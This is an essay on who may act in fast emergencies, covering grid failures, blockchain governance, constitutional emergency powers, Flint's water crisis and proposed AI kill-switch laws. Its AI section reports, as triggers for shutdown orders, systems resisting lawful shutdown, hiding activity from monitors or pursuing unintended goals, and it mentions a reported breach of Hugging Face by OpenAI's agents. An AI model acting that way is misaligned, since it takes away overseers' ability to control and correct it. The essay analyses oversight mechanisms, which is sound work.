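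The public authorities did have plenty of time in earlier years to set a safer operating rule, and a regulator could have done so at an ordinary meeting. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spanish generators were free to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which left little or no margin between permitted operation and shutdown.

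### Texas: nine minutes

The Texas emergency of February 2021 unfolded more slowly, and people in a control room stopped it. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute. It is the report of the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which writes the reliability standards.

Shortly after midnight on 15 February, power stations were failing in the cold faster than ERCOT, the grid operator, could replace them. ERCOT declared the first level of emergency at 12:15 a.m. At 1:20 it ordered local grid companies to disconnect customers using 1,000 MW, and at 1:45 another 1,000 MW. Generators kept failing, and at 1:50 it ordered a further 3,000 MW of cuts. A minute later the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz.

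When the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, a nine-minute timer started on relays that protect generators from running too slowly. If the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz until the timer ran out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was still running. At 1:55 ERCOT ordered another 3,500 MW of power cuts, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below it. A last order at 2:00 brought the total cuts to 10,500 MW.

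Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) gives the widely reported figure of 4 minutes and 37 seconds. This is the time that remained on the timer, and it accurately measures how long the generators had left. It is less certain that the whole grid would have gone dark when the timer ran out. FERC and NERC say only that losing so much generation could have caused a complete blackout.

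Automatic load shedding contributed very little. It was set to cut about 5% of demand at 59.3 hertz, and the lowest frequency recorded that night was 59.304. Only about 276 MW tripped automatically, on relays very close to their threshold. The frequency was low enough to start the generators' timer but too high to trigger most of the relays, so staff had to cut demand themselves.

ERCOT gave five orders in forty minutes, each in response to new failures. It could do so because it already had the authority. A committee would have had to approve each order in time. If approving the orders of 1:50 and 1:55 had taken ten minutes, the timer would probably have run out first.

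By half past two the grid was stable, but a longer emergency had begun. The cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days. Local companies had planned to rotate the cuts so that no neighbourhood went without power for long. They could not do this properly because they had to spare the circuits that served hospitals and other critical customers, and keep at least another quarter of demand in reserve for automatic shedding. Some people had no power for four days in freezing weather. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power at some point. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

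Three days are enough for a public decision about who should get power first. The state's utility commission held an emergency meeting on the first day. Its best-known order from that meeting let wholesale electricity prices rise to the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, to attract more generation. The commission also had time to order that the cuts be shared more fairly, though that would have been harder to carry out because somebody still had to switch the circuits.

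### Compound: seven days

Compound is a better test of slow voting than the power grid, where staff can act without a vote. It is a lending service that runs as software on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to the software, with one vote per token. The software carries out approved changes automatically.

In September 2021 the token holders approved an update to the way Compound rewarded its users with tokens. The update, which took effect on 29 September, contained a mistake that let some users claim far more than they were due. People noticed within hours. Robert Leshner, who founded the company behind Compound, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any correction would take seven days: two for review, three for voting and two more before the change took effect. He estimated that about 280,000 tokens, then worth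 more than $80 million, were at risk.

On 3 October, while the correction was still pending, someone used a function open to anyone to move about 200,000 more tokens, worth more than $60 million, into the faulty part of the system. The correction took effect around 9 October, about ten days after the mistake. By then, some users had returned their tokens after Leshner offered to let them keep a tenth.

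Three features make this an unusually clean test. The public ledger recorded every step, so there is little dispute about the timing. Detection was fast and the software applied the approved correction automatically, so nearly all the delay came from drafting and the voting procedure. The software also enforced that procedure, so no official could shorten or quietly ignore it, as a mayor might in a flood.

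The seven days were meant to give users time to study a change and withdraw their money if they disliked it. A faster vote helps anyone who can assemble a majority quickly, including a thief. Beanstalk, another financial service run by token vote, allowed a large majority to pass an emergency proposal after one day. In April 2022 an attacker briefly borrowed enough tokens to win such a vote alone and used it to drain the service's funds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million.

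Compound differs from a public utility in ways that limit the lesson. Voting power in Compound depends on wealth, as it depends on land at Salt River Project. The losses were in money that users could give back, and the number of tokens in the system capped them, whereas a power cut can kill people. A utility can also turn to staff, manual controls and courts. Compound did have a small group that could pause borrowing and some other functions, but not the rewards, presumably because free tokens did not look dangerous.

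### Which decisions fit which emergencies

Sorting emergencies by speed shows which forms of public decision are realistic. The boundaries between categories are approximate, and a slow procedure may take longer than its minimum time.

| Time until serious harm | Examples | Public decisions that fit | Public decisions that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The Iberian collapse | A rule adopted beforehand that machines carry out | Anything that needs a person's approval during the event |
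| Minutes | The falling frequency in Texas | A plan adopted beforehand that control-room staff carry out | Any meeting, and usually a call to an elected official |
| Hours to a few days | The town's reservoir; the three days of power cuts in Texas; Compound's payouts | A decision by an official on call; a council meeting at an hour's notice, or at a day's notice if enough time remains | A public consultation; a seven-day vote |
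| Weeks or longer | Drought; lead in drinking water | Ordinary council meetings, public hearings, a short citizens' panel, sometimes a court | A referendum, unless several months remain |

In the first two rows, democratic control depends entirely on authorising actions in advance and checking afterwards whether the machine or the staff followed the rule. The third row is the most debatable, because an hour more or less can decide whether elected members take part.

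Automation can shorten the time available for a decision as well as lengthen it. Red Eléctrica notes that newer solar plants can change their output within seconds when the market price moves, before the grid's own regulation has responded. RAND, a US research organisation, describes AI tools as creating a grid that works by the second, faster than its operators can respond. When its researchers simulated a grid thousands of times, overall performance began to slip as more operators got AI, because those without it struggled to understand what the others were doing. That result comes from a model, but it suggests that one company's faster controller can leave another company less time to decide.

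A single event can also belong in several rows. In Texas, the cold front appeared in forecasts in early February, more than a week before the nine minutes. That was enough time to check which customers the cuts would hit. Most of the natural gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of protected customers, and cutting off their electricity contributed to the shortage of gas, which power stations needed as fuel. After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators had also recommended preparing power stations for winter, so the state had had ten years to decide that question.

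### When officials say there is no time

Officials have reasons to describe a slow emergency as a fast one, since an emergency label can spare them a hearing, a competitive tender or an awkward vote. The claim may also be sincere, because a problem ignored for a year can become urgent in its last week.

In January 2018, after about three years of drought had lowered Cape Town's reservoirs, the mayor announced that the city would probably have to shut off most taps in April. Even then, the city had about three months, enough for several council meetings. Residents cut their use sharply, rain came, and the shut-off never happened. But acting earlier could have allowed milder restrictions than the limit of 50 litres per person per day that the city imposed in February.

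When water is contaminated, the time available for a decision depends on the contaminant. Lead harms people over months and years, and in Flint, Michigan, residents complained about their water for well over a year before the city changed its source. Bacteria can make people ill within days. In May 2000, a laboratory told the water utility in Walkerton, Ontario, that it had found *E. coli* in the town's supply. The utility's manager hid the result from health officials, who became suspicious and issued a boil-water notice four days later. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. A public inquiry estimated that prompt disclosure would have prevented 300 to 400 of the illnesses. The delay was in detecting the contamination. Health officials could issue the notice without a meeting, so relaxing the rules for council meetings would not have made it any faster.

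A council that is told there is no time can ask how each part of the time estimate was reached and when staff first knew of the problem. It can also decide the urgent parts first. A boil-water notice may have to go out tonight, but a ten-year contract to draw the town's water from another river can wait for a meeting that residents can attend.

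## Who may act when there is no time to deliberate?

A boil-water notice can go out immediately only if someone already has the power to issue it. A community can prepare by giving emergency powers to a machine that follows a rule, a named officer, or a small standing committee that acts for the full governing body. The public then exercises its authority before the emergency, by setting the terms for using those powers, and afterwards, by reviewing what happened and changing the terms or replacing the people.

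### Rules that act automatically

Automatic load shedding is the clearest working example of a pre-authorised action, and in North America several bodies share approval of its settings. NERC's standard PRC-006 requires each regional load-shedding plan to stabilise the grid when generation falls short of demand by up to 25%. A ballot pool drawn largely from the electricity industry votes on such standards, which become binding only when the federal regulator, FERC, approves them. Regional planners then choose the grid frequencies that trigger cuts and the percentage of demand to cut at each. In Texas, these settings are in the rules of the grid operator, ERCOT, and since 2021 the state's utility commission has had to approve any change to those rules.

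European Union law sets when grid operators must cut electricity demand and by how much. A 2017 Commission regulation requires operators in continental Europe to start when grid frequency falls to 49 hertz, cutting at least 5% of national load. By 48 hertz they must have cut about 45% in total, in at least six steps of no more than 10% each. The regulation creates a category of high-priority users, whom operators should disconnect last. National regulators, or another body the state designates, approve the list of these users or the principles for choosing them.

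Neither set of rules names a neighbourhood. The local grid company usually decides which circuits go in which group, so the choice that divides residents most gets the least public approval. Regulators can go further. California's utility commission decides which kinds of customer are exempt from rotating power cuts, and the utility PG&E prints each customer's outage block on the bill. But control-room staff order those cuts. When cuts are automatic, customers rarely learn which relay would disconnect them.

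Afterwards, somebody has to check whether the machine followed the rule and whether the rule was any good. PRC-006 covers part of this by giving planners a year to assess how the plan performed if a section of the grid breaks away and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays. The Iberian relays would pass the first check because they worked as designed, but they were designed for a different kind of failure, and an automatic rule can only deal with dangers its designers foresaw.

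An automatic emergency action also needs a trigger that a sensor can measure. A relay can act when the grid's frequency falls to 59.3 hertz. If the trigger requires judgement, such as whether a smell at the waterworks "endangers public health", a person has to start the action.

### A named officer

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic signals across much of the city went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars stopped in junctions and held up traffic. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently succeeded.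 Mayor Daniel Lurie called the company and asked it to take its cars off the streets. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next day.

The mayor had to ask because the relevant power did not exist yet. California's Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, gave emergency officials that power from 1 July 2026. An official may now send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that marks out an area, and the company must direct its driverless cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

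This delegation is well made in some respects. The legislature settled in advance who may give the order, what it can require and how fast the company must respond. The power is also narrow, since it can clear an area but cannot shut down the company. But it would probably have helped only partly during the blackout. A car waiting at a junction for remote staff cannot leave until they answer, and a message covering half the city would send every car past more dark signals on its way out. For that kind of failure, the city would have done better with a rule agreed beforehand, such as one requiring cars to pull over when remote staff have too many requests to handle.

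The choice of officer matters as much as the wording of the power. A health officer can judge a contaminated water sample better than a mayor can, and has less to lose politically by issuing an unpopular notice. The officer needs a deputy, and the deputy needs a backup, because either may be unavailable when an emergency happens, for example on a public holiday. Legal protection for decisions made in good faith makes officers less likely to hesitate, but it also weakens one of the checks on careless decisions.

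The main democratic advantage of this arrangement is that the council has a single person to question afterwards. It can require a written account within a day or two, cancel any part of the order still in force, and replace the officer. None of this can undo an outage, so the more damage an officer could do before review, the shorter the delegation should be. Mushkani's proposal for overrides follows this principle, giving a duty engineer hours and a civic board weeks.

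### A small standing body

Some emergencies leave a day or two to decide and raise questions too large for one official, such as whose water to ration. A smaller body, chosen in advance, can then act for the full assembly. Article 53a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, establishes such a body for war, a Joint Committee of 48 members that is in effect a miniature parliament. Two thirds come from the Bundestag, the elected chamber, in proportion to the strength of the parties, and one third from the Bundesrat, which represents the sixteen states. Members of the federal government may not take the Bundestag's seats, and the states may not instruct their members how to vote.

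The committee replaces parliament only in a "state of defence", when an armed attack on Germany has begun or is imminent. Ordinarily the Bundestag declares this, at the government's request and with the Bundesrat's consent, by two thirds of the votes cast. If the situation demands immediate action and the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, the committee may make the declaration by its own two-thirds vote. To pass laws in parliament's place, it must also determine by a two-thirds vote that the Bundestag cannot meet. If an attack has begun and no competent authority can act at once, Article 115a of the Basic Law automatically treats the declaration as made from the moment of the attack.

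The committee may not amend the Basic Law, suspend any part of it, or impair the work of the Constitutional Court. Its laws lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends. Parliament can repeal them at any time and can also end the state of defence. These provisions date from 1968. Their design is careful, but it is untested because the committee has never had to act.

The Bundestag fills its seats on the committee in proportion to party strength, so the committee reproduces the majorities of the full chamber. This is by design, but it also carries over the chamber's faults. If the invented town gave each district one seat on an emergency committee, North and Centre would outvote South, as they did in the referendum. A protection for homes with medical devices therefore has to bind the committee too, as the Basic Law binds the German one.

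Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply for the Ethereum blockchain, has a standing body that can act in emergencies. Holders of its token vote on changes to the software, and an important change takes about five weeks. They also elect a twelve-member Security Council, six members at a time. If nine members sign, the council can change the software immediately. Arbitrum's constitution reserves this power for security emergencies, such as a critical flaw, and requires the council to publish a full account of what it did and why. Token holders can remove members or curtail the power.

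In April 2026 the Arbitrum council used the power against an attacker who had robbed another service, Kelp DAO, and was holding about 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, then worth roughly $71 million. Two days after the theft, the council moved the ether to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it. A five-week vote would have given the attacker time to move it elsewhere. But the theft did not come from a flaw in Arbitrum's own software, so the council was interpreting "security emergency" broadly. Few people will object to the result, but the council could also freeze an honest user's money with the same nine signatures.

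Requiring more signatures makes the council safer but slower to act. Suppose each of the twelve members has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others. At least nine will answer in that time about 79% of the time. If seven signatures were enough, the council could act within the hour about 98% of the time, but an impostor would need to steal only seven keys. Members who all live in one town sleep and take holidays at the same times, so their council would probably do worse than these figures.

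### The parts of an emergency power

A law that creates an emergency power must specify who declares the emergency, who uses the power, what triggers it, what it may not affect, when it expires and who ratifies it. Where time allows, one body should declare the emergency and another should use the power, since an official who gains authority by declaring an emergency has a reason to declare one. The German arrangement mostly separates these roles, except when the Joint Committee has to declare the emergency itself.

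In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American law professor Bruce Ackerman focused most on how emergency powers should expire. He proposed that a president should be able to act alone for only a week or two after a major terrorist attack, until Congress could consider the matter. A simple majority in Congress could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and a limit of about 45 days on detaining a suspect without the usual evidence.

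On a council of 25, the rising majorities would require 13, 15, 18 and then 20 votes. After about six months, any six members could therefore end the emergency. On a council of seven, they would require four, five, five and then six votes, because each vote is a large share of the total. Two members could then end an emergency that the other five believed was still going on.

The rising majorities apply only to the emergency procedure, so the end of emergency rationing in a drought need not empty the reservoir. After two months, a council has had time to hold a hearing and adopt the same rationing as an ordinary rule by simple majority, and the rising threshold gives it a reason to do so. The scheme becomes dangerous if the ordinary procedure is itself blocked, or if the emergency power is the only thing protecting a minority such as South.

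South Africa's constitution, which Ackerman took as a precedent, contains a shorter version. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and each later one needs 60%. But a strict emergency clause does little to restrain a government that can use a less demanding law instead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government relied on a disaster statute that let a minister renew the measures every month without a vote in the Assembly.

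Switzerland relies more on its voters than on rising majorities in parliament. Article 165 of its constitution allows parliament to declare a law urgent, by a majority of all the members of each chamber, and bring it into force at once. An urgent law must have an end date. If it is to last more than a year, 50,000 voters, a little under 1% of the electorate, can demand a referendum by signing a petition within 100 days. The law then lapses a year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then, and parliament may not renew a law that voters have rejected. An urgent law with no basis in the constitution can last more than a year only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approve it within that year, even if nobody petitions for a vote.

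The COVID-19 Act went through this procedure. The Swiss government had managed the first months of the pandemic largely by ordinance. Parliament passed the act on 25 September 2020 to give many of those measures a legal basis, and most of it took effect the next day. Opponents collected the signatures, and on 13 June 2021 about 60% of voters approved the act. Voters approved later amendments in November 2021 and June 2023, each time by about 62%. If they had rejected the act in the first vote, it would have stayed in force until 25 September 2021 to give officials time to wind it down.

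By the time of the first referendum, the government had used the act for almost nine months, and a no vote would not have recovered the money already spent. But voters still had real power, and opponents had a lawful way to contest the measures while they were in force. The procedure also suits infrastructure. In September 2022, during Europe's energy crisis, the Swiss parliament passed an urgent law, valid until the end of 2026, that allowed the state to lend to large electricity companies in danger of collapse.

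| | Ackerman's scheme | German Joint Committee | Swiss urgent law | Arbitrum council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency? | The president | The Bundestag with the Bundesrat, or the committee if the Bundestag cannot meet | A majority of all members in each chamber | The council |
| Who uses the power? | The president | The committee | Parliament passes the law and the government applies it | The council, with nine of twelve signatures |
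| What starts it? | A major terrorist attack | An armed attack, or an imminent one | A need for law that cannot wait | A security emergency |
| What may it not touch? | Detention beyond about 45 days without the usual evidence | The Basic Law and the Constitutional Court's work | The constitution, for more than a year, unless people and cantons agree | Matters other than security |
| When does it expire? | After a week or two, then about every two months | At the latest six months after the state of defence ends | On its end date, or after a year if voters have not approved it in a referendum that was due | An action has no set end |
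| Who ratifies it? | Congress, by rising majorities | Nobody has to, but parliament can repeal the laws | Voters, if enough of them ask | Nobody has to, but token holders can curtail the power |

A town could combine several of these. If its main pump failed, the duty manager could ration water for up to 24 hours by closing valves on a list the council had approved. A committee of councillors could continue the rationing for a week, after which it would lapse unless the full council voted to keep it. Each handover would give the decision to a body with more democratic authority, at about the time it could realistically meet.

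### Proposed powers to stop AI models

None of these powers applies to the company that supplies a learned model to a utility. Since July 2026, American politicians have proposed powers that would, but none had become law by early December. The proposals target AI developers and their products, not utilities as such.

The most detailed proposal is a bill in Congress from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The sponsors complain in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to rely on an export law when it shut down the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to cut off a user, suspend access or shut a system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland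 Security, acting through the director of CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to use it.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary may issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding what it is doing from its monitors, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure is concerned. The order must be proportionate,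 so a minor incident should not lead to a full shutdown.

The act allows fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would quickly ruin it. A company that earns a hundred times as much would lose about 15% of its daily revenue, and could keep paying for some time if it were determined to defy the order.

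The bill defines how an order starts much more clearly than how it ends. An order has no expiry date, and nobody outside the executive branch has to ratify it. The secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no vote. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, after which the request counts as refused, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But a city that lost a service because of the order gets no appeal, and non-public information submitted by companies is exempt from freedom-of-information laws under the bill.

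The secretary would also have to update, by rule each year, the act's definitions of the companies and systems it covers. This would keep the law current with the technology, but it would also allow the official who holds the power to change its scope.

It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the incidents that prompted it. Its sponsors present it as a response to the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill may not cover the concern behind the June order either. Anthropic believed that concern was a way around a model's safeguards, which is not clearly on the bill's list of covered incidents.

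On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. Shutdown powers are among several ideas for AI legislation in the next Congress, but lawmakers have not agreed on which to adopt, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

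California's plan is at an earlier legal stage but addresses in more detail how an order would end. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September and released it on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that it would also apply when the company is unable to act.

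State officials would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. They could therefore act before any harm, whereas the federal bill requires an incident first. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect at once, but that the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate every order and update its safety guidance. Because officials would judge when the danger had passed, the order's end would be easier to dispute than a fixed date.

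The plan would also shorten the deadline for reporting most serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Even 24 hours is too slow for power-grid emergencies, so the state would depend on the developer to act first. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised CalMatters that he will work with them on "real shutdown authority".

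One of the bills before New York City's council would make it unlawful to market, sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless an outside party has validated them and a human operator can shut them down, according to Shore News Network. Each violation could cost up to $25,000. All 51 members examined the bills at a hearing on 5 October but had not passed them at that point. Because the bill covers deployment, it might apply to a utility that runs such a model itself, but as reported it gives no city official the power to order a shutdown.

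| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan | New York City bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop? | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | Nobody; a human operator must be able to stop the model |
| What starts it? | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | Not applicable |
| Whom does it cover? | Companies with systems above $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | Developers of large AI models | Those who market, sell or deploy certain models in the city |
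| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | For the legislature to decide | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| When does a stop end? | No set date | When the danger has passed | Not applicable |
| Status | In committee on 26 November 2026 | Recommendations only | Under consideration in early October 2026 |

An order of either kind assumes that somebody can carry it out. Al Bayan reports that the California plan acknowledges that it would be hard to disable a model already running on independent outside servers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate how ready governments are to stop AI by various technical means. They see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centres or restricting what happens inside them, but controls built into the chips do not yet exist even as working prototypes. The three work at an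 institute that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and they had a worldwide halt in mind, which is far more than one state would need. Still, their advice to build the means of stopping AI before an emergency applies at any scale.

A utility that depends on a large model should also prepare for an order that shuts the model down. The federal bill would have the secretary, when writing the rules, consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require that dependent operations can move to a backup system. But the developer would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable" and as soon as practicable after the order, so a waterworks might not find out until its controller stopped working.

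## What goes wrong when power is handed over in an emergency?

An emergency power can do harm even if it has a clear trigger, firm limits and an end date. Officials may use it for purposes largely unrelated to the emergency, or keep it after the danger has passed. They may shut out the people who would have noticed a mistake, or act on a false alarm.

An emergency lets officials push through a disputed policy without the usual hearings and votes. Giving the power up afterwards is politically risky, because voters will blame whoever ended the emergency if a disaster follows, but they seldom blame anyone for ending it a month late. In November 1979, President Carter declared a national emergency over the American hostages in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but his successors were still renewing the emergency in 2024.

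Councils and public hearings also detect errors, because a resident with brown tap water can complain to someone who needs her vote. An official who replaces the council hears fewer complaints and has less reason to act on them.

### Flint under emergency managers

Flint, Michigan, is a city of about 100,000 people that has lost most of its car factories. In 2011 the governor declared a financial emergency there and appointed an emergency manager, who took over the powers of the mayor and council. Four people held the post between December 2011 and April 2015. Ken Sikkema, a former state Senate leader who later co-chaired the official inquiry, described a manager's control as "virtually dictatorial" in Michigan Public's *Task force* (2016). Michigan's voters had repealed the law that authorized the post in November 2012, but weeks later the legislature passed a similar law with a spending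 item attached, which exempted it from another referendum.

Flint's emergency was financial. The city bought treated water from Detroit, and in March 2013 its council voted 7–1 to join a new pipeline from Lake Huron that was expected to be cheaper. The pipeline would take about three years to build, and the council never voted on which water source to use in the meantime. The inquiry confirmed that emergency managers chose the Flint River, according to MIRS News Service's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016). The city switched to the river on 25 April 2014.

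Detroit's water contained orthophosphate, a chemical that forms a crust inside pipes that keeps lead out of the water. The river water was more corrosive, and Flint's treatment plant added nothing to protect the pipes. The crust broke down and lead got into the water. Federal rules required a city of Flint's size to control corrosion, but the state's Department of Environmental Quality told plant staff that they could monitor the water for a year first.

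Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell. In August and September 2014 the city told some of them to boil it because of bacteria. In October General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant because it corroded the parts. In January 2015 Detroit offered to reconnect Flint and waive the $4 million fee, but the emergency manager declined.

On 23 March 2015, Flint's council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water, but the vote was not binding because the city was under emergency management. The emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, called the vote "incomprehensible" because Detroit's water would cost more than $12 million a year, and he maintained that the river water met state and federal standards. He left the next month, but a condition of a $7 million state loan barred the city from going back to Detroit's water without the state's permission.

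In September 2015 researchers from Virginia Tech reported high lead levels in Flint's tap water, and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, reported a rise in lead in children's blood. State officials at first disputed both findings but later accepted them. Flint returned to Detroit's water on 16 October.

The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later compared blood tests from Flint's children under six and found that the share above its reference level for lead rose from 3.1% before the switch to 5.0% in the months after it. After statistical adjustments, a child was 46% more likely to exceed that level than before the switch. Lead in blood falls by about half in a month, so the tests probably missed some children's peaks. Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia caused by bacteria that thrive in poorly disinfected water, also sickened about 90 people in the surrounding county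 in 2014 and 2015, and 12 of them died. Researchers disagree about how many of those cases the switch caused.

### What the loss of local control caused

The governor appointed a five-member task force to investigate the Flint water crisis, and it held his own administration mainly responsible. Torrence (2016), in *Flint Water Advisory Task Force Issues Final Report on Flint Water Crisis*, quotes the task force as blaming both the state agencies' failures and the "appointed emergency managers' misjudgments". Egan and Dolan (2016), in *Task Force Slams Flint Crisis, Demands Review Of Emergency Manager Law*, report that it also concluded the emergency manager law had contributed by removing checks and balances. Local control would probably have changed only some of the harmful decisions.

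| Decision | Who made it | Would local control have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| To use the river until the pipeline was ready | Emergency managers | Uncertain, because the council wanted the pipeline's savings but never voted on the river |
| To leave out corrosion treatment | Plant staff, on the state environmental agency's advice | Probably not |
| To stay on the river after March 2015 | The emergency manager, then the state | Yes, because the council had voted to leave |
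| To dismiss the evidence of lead | Mainly the state environmental agency | Probably not |

The lead contamination itself was mostly a technical and regulatory failure. Chris Kolb, the other co-chair, said at the report's release that officials at the state agency "never backed off those decisions no matter how many red flags they saw", according to Michigan Public (2016). Such failures also happen under elected governments. Newark, New Jersey, had an elected mayor and council when its corrosion treatment stopped working, and the city kept insisting for more than a year that its water was safe. Flint's elected mayor, Dayne Walling, drank tap water on local television in July 2015 to reassure residents.

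The loss of local control did its clearest damage after the council voted on 23 March 2015 to stop using river water. Flint used the river for 539 days, 207 of them after the vote. Reconnection took about a week once the state agreed to it in October, so obeying the council could have cut the period of exposure by more than a third. The councillors did not know about the lead, but they reached the right decision by responding to foul-smelling water and angry residents.

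Failing to use an emergency power can also do harm. The inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency found that in June 2015 the agency had enough authority and information to issue an emergency order on Flint's water. It did not issue one until January 2016.

### Seven emergency orders for one coal plant

The main current American dispute over emergency powers and infrastructure is also in Michigan. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the energy secretary order almost any temporary change to how the grid runs in an emergency. The emergency can result from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or fuel, "or other causes". In 2015 Congress limited orders that conflict with environmental rules to 90 days each, but the secretary can renew them indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026).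 Earlier secretaries used the power mainly for storms, heatwaves and other short crises. For example, a 2023 order let some Texas power stations exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the two years since. The Congressional Research Service notes that many of the 61 were ordinary responses to bad weather, including 20 for a single winter storm. But the Energy Department has also started using the orders to stop power stations from closing, at seven plants so far.

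It began with J.H. Campbell, a 1,420-megawatt coal plant. The main owner, Consumers Energy, had announced in 2021 that it would close the plant, and had bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant. The state's utility commission and the regional grid operator, MISO, approved the closure. On 23 May 2025, eight days before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered the company and MISO to keep the plant available. Neither they nor the commission had asked for this, according to Earthjustice's *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-25-3* (2025), filed for the order's opponents. Each order can last at most 90 days, but Secretary Chris Wright has issued a new one every time the last was about to expire. The seventh runs until 12 February 2027, according to the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). By then, the orders will have kept the plant open for 630 days.

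The Department of Energy's sixth order, *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), sets out the government's case. Data centres are driving up demand, while Michigan has lost about 2,700 megawatts of coal capacity since 2020. New gas plants may have to wait up to seven years for turbines. In January 2026 NERC, the standards body, rated the region at high risk of shortages over the next five years, and MISO had to declare an energy emergency during a winter storm. The department's best argument is that closing a coal plant is hard to reverse, because the workers leave, the permits lapse and the owner starts to dismantle it.

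Critics reply that the evidence for an immediate shortage was weak. The NERC assessment behind the first order rated MISO's risk as elevated but also found adequate resources for normal peak demand. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that NERC had earlier rated the region's long-term risk as high, then lowered the rating because of a "data mismatch". By summer 2026 NERC rated the risk as normal. Gavin McCabe, a lawyer for one of the groups that sued, told Grist in *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency’* that the emergency looked like a pretext for helping the coal industry, and pointed out that the administration was also blocking new sources of energy. By mid-August the administration had committed about $4 billion to paying companies to abandon offshore wind projects.

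The sixth order cites a presidential memorandum on expanding the supply of coal. An official who wants to help coal can also sincerely fear blackouts, but most of the stated reasons describe a shortage that develops over years, which leaves time for ordinary hearings. The difficulty of reopening a plant could justify one 90-day delay while the state reconsidered the closure, but it is a weak reason for seven such delays.

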